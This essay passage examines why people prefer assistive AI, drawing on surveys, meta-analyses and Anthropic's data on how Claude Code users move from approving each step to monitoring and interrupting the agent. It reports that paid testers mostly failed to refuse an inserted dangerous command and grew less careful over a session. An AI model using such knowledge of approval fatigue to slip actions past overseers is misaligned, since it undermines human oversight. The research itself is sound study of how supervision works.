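Saving time may explain why the benefits officer wants to start from a draft, but not why she would insist on approving one that was almost certainly right. Suppose the vendor improved the tool until only one letter in 10,000 contained an error. If she had insisted on approval only because she doubted the tool, she could now let it send letters by itself. If she insisted because her manager would blame her for the one bad letter, or because she liked the work, she would still want to approve them. If she feared for her job, the improvement would make her more anxious.

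### Five explanations

| Why people might prefer assistive AI | What happens as AI becomes more accurate | Could source citations help? | Could an approval step help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They doubt its accuracy | The preference fades | Yes, by letting people check statements | Yes, by letting people stop the errors they notice |
| They answer for the result | It lasts while a person is liable | Partly, as evidence for the decision | Yes, if they can change or stop the draft |
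| They fear that AI ignores the individual case | It lasts unless AI also takes account of personal circumstances | Partly, if the links lead to the person's own records | Yes, if the reviewer considers those circumstances |
| They enjoy the work or find it meaningful | It lasts for the parts they enjoy | No | Hardly, because approving a letter isn't writing one |
| They fear for their jobs | It may grow stronger | No | Hardly, because the office may need fewer people to approve letters than to write them |

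Neither feature does much about lost enjoyment or lost jobs.

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed the explanation about individual cases in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). As Wheeler and colleagues summarise it, people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. A patient can accept that an AI is right more often than a doctor and still believe her own case is unusual. In the benefits letter, the tool ignored the claimant's stay in hospital, which did make his case unusual.

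Bohlen and colleagues list two remedies from earlier research, each for a different cause. Longoni and her co-authors presented the algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics, while Dietvorst's team gave people some control over its output. One remedy can't replace the other, since being able to adjust a forecast doesn't reassure a patient that the algorithm considered her case. Presenting an algorithm as personalised can also reassure people without changing how it works. A link to the claimant's discharge letter would be better evidence that a tool had considered the case, since it would at least show that the tool had found the document.

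### What workers worry about

Shao and colleagues asked American workers how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, and 28.0% expressed fear, concern or another negative feeling. Of these, 45.0% doubted AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, 23.0% feared losing their jobs to it, and 16.3% thought it lacked human qualities. The last group included workers who worried about losing the human touch, creative control or their say in decisions.

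Doubt about accuracy was the most common concern, but only about 13% of all the workers mentioned it, and about 6% mentioned job loss. The question wasn't about concerns, so others may have had the same worries without mentioning them. Liability was not among the three leading concerns, perhaps because professionals take it for granted. Some complaints about accuracy may have been about tools getting a decision wrong because they overlooked a detail of the case, such as a hospital stay. If doubt about accuracy was the main reason for the preference, better models should have weakened that preference since the survey.

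Wheeler and colleagues' survey lets us compare some of the explanations. They estimated how people's answers about a task related to how much of it they wanted AI to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Each estimate adjusts for the other answers, the type of task and the respondent's background.

| Difference between respondents | Difference in how much they wanted AI to do |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
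| One point more willing to let AI take the lead | +0.20 |
| Had already used AI for the task | +0.16 |
| Expected to save more money, by one point | +0.07 |
| One point more worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 |
| One point more concerned about privacy | 0.00 (not significant) |

Trust had by far the strongest association, about six times as strong as worry about fulfilment. This fits the explanation based on accuracy, but people can distrust an AI for other reasons, such as believing it will ignore their circumstances. Asking people whether they trust an AI to complete a task is also close to asking whether they would let it do the task.

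The result on previous use suggests that experience weakens the preference for human involvement, but people who were keen to hand over a task may have tried AI for it sooner. The survey did not measure liability or fear of losing one's job, so it provides no way to compare those explanations with the others.

### Answering for the AI's decision

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management who already used AI in their jobs. They spoke with each person at their workplace for about an hour and a half, and identified three roles that AI played.

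| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags an anomaly on a scan | The radiologist | A way to verify the suggestion |
| Arbiter | Software approves or refuses a loan | The software | Reasons and alternatives to give the customer |
| Manager | Software sets the shifts | The software, in practice | A way to inspect and contest its patterns over time |

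Lee and colleagues describe a mismatch in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. Bank staff, for example, had to explain refusals they had not decided on. This supports the explanation based on liability, because even if a more accurate system wrongly refused fewer people, staff would still have to explain decisions they had not made.

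The study also shows how assistive AI can become autonomous in practice. Lee and colleagues classed some systems as managers even though they only made recommendations, because people had come to be expected to follow those recommendations. The locked version of the approval step, in which rejecting a draft counts against the officer's team, could have the same effect.

The sample was small, and each role came from a different field, so some differences between roles may reflect differences between medicine, banking and management. The interviews covered scan-reading tools, loan systems and scheduling software, not tools that draft documents. The interviews are better evidence of how responsibility can become separate from control than of how common this is among professionals.

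### Work that people want to keep

If people choose which tasks to keep by how much they enjoy them, they should give AI the drudgery. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all. They compared the tasks AI was most likely to affect, according to an index based on patents, with the others. Workers associated the tasks AI was more likely to affect more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the others more with relationships, emotional awareness and meeting people in person.

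AI may therefore improve fastest at work that people would rather not give up. People could keep preferring assistive AI for those tasks even if nobody doubted the results. But Ranjit and colleagues measured how workers felt about tasks, not whether they would refuse to hand them over, and patents are an imperfect guide to what AI will do in a particular office. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers' most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, so many evidently still had drudgery they wanted to hand over.

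Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted AI least for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51 out of 4, compared with 1.93 for creative work and 2.37 for communication. They also cite a study in which young professionals felt that ChatGPT undermined their sense of accomplishment when it removed the challenge and authorship from their work. Requiring a person to approve the AI's draft doesn't restore that challenge or authorship. An officer who enjoys writing difficult letters might prefer a tool that looks up the rules and leaves the writing to her, although this would save less time.

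### When people favour AI

Experiments on algorithm aversion have produced conflicting results, and several recent meta-analyses combine them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It finds that people favour AI over humans only when they consider the AI more capable and see no need for personalisation. They preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations in those situations and humans by 0.50 in all others.

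According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), which reproduces a press release about the research, gives the contrasting example of skin cancer, for which people might want a doctor even if an AI were more accurate.

If this account is right, greater accuracy alone won't end the preference for human involvement in individual cases. The officer and the claimant might both be happy for AI to copy dates from a tenancy agreement, but want a person to consider whether the hospital stay excuses the delay. However, the figure of 0.50 combines situations where AI seemed less capable, people wanted personalisation, or both, so it doesn't show how much each matters. Also, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation, and their ratings may differ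 from what participants believed.

Other meta-analyses find a smaller average aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with consumers and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, also finds a small, decreasing reluctance. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) still find that customers respond less favourably on average when companies introduce AI agents, which they define to include chatbots and recommendation algorithms.

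These analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than the number of participants suggests. Most of the comparisons are also between AI and humans, or between having AI and not having it. People could become less averse to AI and still want to approve what it writes.

People seem more cautious about AI advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they only evaluated it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) similarly found no systematic preference for human answers when people evaluated answers to economic questions. Surveys in which people only imagine an AI tool could therefore understate how much they would want a human involved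 in their own decisions.

Higher stakes may increase this caution. In the laboratory experiment *When it really matters* (2026), people were less willing to use an algorithm for particularly important decisions, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert. If they had cared only about accuracy, higher stakes should have made the algorithm more attractive. Fear of regret or blame could explain the result, as could a belief that people should make important decisions. The evidence on stakes is mixed, however. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, a task's effect on other people's well-being did not independently predict how much of it respondents wanted AI to do.

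### From approving to watching

Researchers need to follow regular AI users to find out whether the preference lasts. The most detailed data come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

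| Form of supervision | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupting the agent | About 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions in the figures for automatic approval, and around 10 in the figures for interruptions. Automatic approval passed 40% by about 750 sessions.

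The two trends can be parts of a single change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when necessary. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes a mistake at the seventh. A new user who approves every step can refuse that one without interrupting. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval sees the mistake as it happens and presses "stop". Both users catch the mistake, but the experienced user gives permission less often and interrupts more often.

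Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It also says that approving each step becomes less practical as a task grows. Among agents that other developers built with its models, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

If Anthropic is right, experienced users gave up checking each step but continued to interrupt the agent. They may trust it with individual steps without wanting it to be fully autonomous. This would fit the accuracy explanation, since people who see an agent do well have less reason to check each step. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better performance may therefore reduce the need to intervene, even though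 interruptions rise with experience among users more broadly.

### Other readings of the figures

Experienced users may differ from new ones for reasons other than experience. Anthropic published the figures on automatic approval on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These very heavy users evidently found the agent useful, while people who disliked it may have left long before. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical new user would behave the same way after 750 sessions.

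The averages may also combine two groups of experienced users, one that approves everything and pays little attention, and another that approves each step and interrupts often. Together they could produce both increases without anyone moving from approving to watching. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data don't show whether they were watching those turns.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, had frozen or was doing too much, and in 7% they stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

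Default settings also make it harder to tell what users prefer. Because Claude Code originally asked for permission at every step, people who used automatic approval had to choose it, which is some evidence that they wanted it. But a new user might have wanted it from the start and taken a while to find the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so that an automated check now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. Any later rise in automatic approval will partly reflect the new default rather than a growing preference for autonomy.

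People may also abandon step-by-step approval because it gives them little protection. While preparing the new default, Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that repeated requests tire people.

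People don't seem to treat every request for approval this way. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Plans may need correcting more often, but they also give people a real choice. A drafting tool could similarly ask the officer to approve its choice of rules before it writes the letter, when she might still think of the hospital exception.

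Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let the agent do more, so the company has an interest in presenting fewer approvals as mature supervision. It uses the study to argue against rules that require people to approve every action, saying such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". That argument doesn't directly apply to a drafting tool that asks for approval once per letter. The study also covers only Anthropic's own models, and Claude itself classified much of the data.

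Code is also easier to supervise than a letter. A programmer can run a program, see a test fail and restore the previous version. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to monitoring may be slower or take a different form where checking the output requires the same expertise as producing it, and mentions law and medicine as fields where checking takes more effort. Only 0.8% of the actions it examined on its developer platform appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Sending the refusal letter would also be irreversible.

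The officer also has little to watch, because the tool may finish the letter in seconds. An office could try to imitate monitoring by holding unapproved letters for a day while she checked a sample and stopped any that looked wrong. She would read fewer letters, but she would have no equivalent of a failed test to alert her to the missing hospital exception. Unless she picked that letter and compared it with the file, the office would probably learn of the error only when the claimant appealed.

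### Working with AI outside coding

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its products, covers a wider range of work. It classes a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little input, and as augmented when the user develops or checks work with the AI, or uses it to learn something. Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of augmented conversations on its chatbot rose five percentage points to 52% in November 2025, while the automated share fell four points to 45%. Automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land.

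These figures show no steady move towards handing tasks over, but they don't measure preference alone. Between the reports, the chatbot gained features, including the ability to create files, and the mix of users and tasks changed. Among businesses that built Claude into their own software, most use was still automated in November, which Anthropic attributes to the nature of that software.

Experienced users of the chatbot tend to delegate less than newer users, whereas automatic approval of code is more common among experienced users. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were more likely to revise work together with Claude and much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed,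 after adjustment for task, model, country and other factors.

They may have learned that working with the AI produces better results. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and the company acknowledges that people who did badly may have stopped using the chatbot and so dropped out of the comparison. Early users may also have differed from later ones from the start. The same kinds of selection affect the coding data, so neither comparison shows how experience changes an individual.

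The product seems to influence how much people delegate. Anthropic's June report (2026) compared how people produced blog posts and articles. The median conversation in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction. The requests were similar, and across all tasks, Claude Code users gave the AI more autonomy even when both products used the same model. People who choose a coding agent to write a blog post may like delegating, but a chat window also encourages replies more than an agent working alone does.

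The June report also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 regular users. People who automated more were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and the meaning of their work over the next year. This could mean delegating reduces fear, or that fearful people delegate less, as the job-loss explanation predicts. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasm for AI causes both the optimism and the delegation.

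When asked about their hopes for the economy in ten years, over half of the survey's respondents mentioned meaningful work alongside AI, careers that still mattered or new kinds of jobs. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their work. The two hopes are compatible, and even these regular users often wanted people to keep a role. But the respondents were far from typical workers. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12% were women.

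The Economic Index cannot show whether people stop approving what AI writes, because an "automated" conversation need not involve autonomous AI. A lawyer who requests a brief with one instruction, then spends an hour checking it before filing, still makes the final decision. The classification records only how she obtained the draft. To see whether her supervision changed with experience, researchers would have to follow her drafts from request to filing and record what she read, what she changed and which errors she missed.
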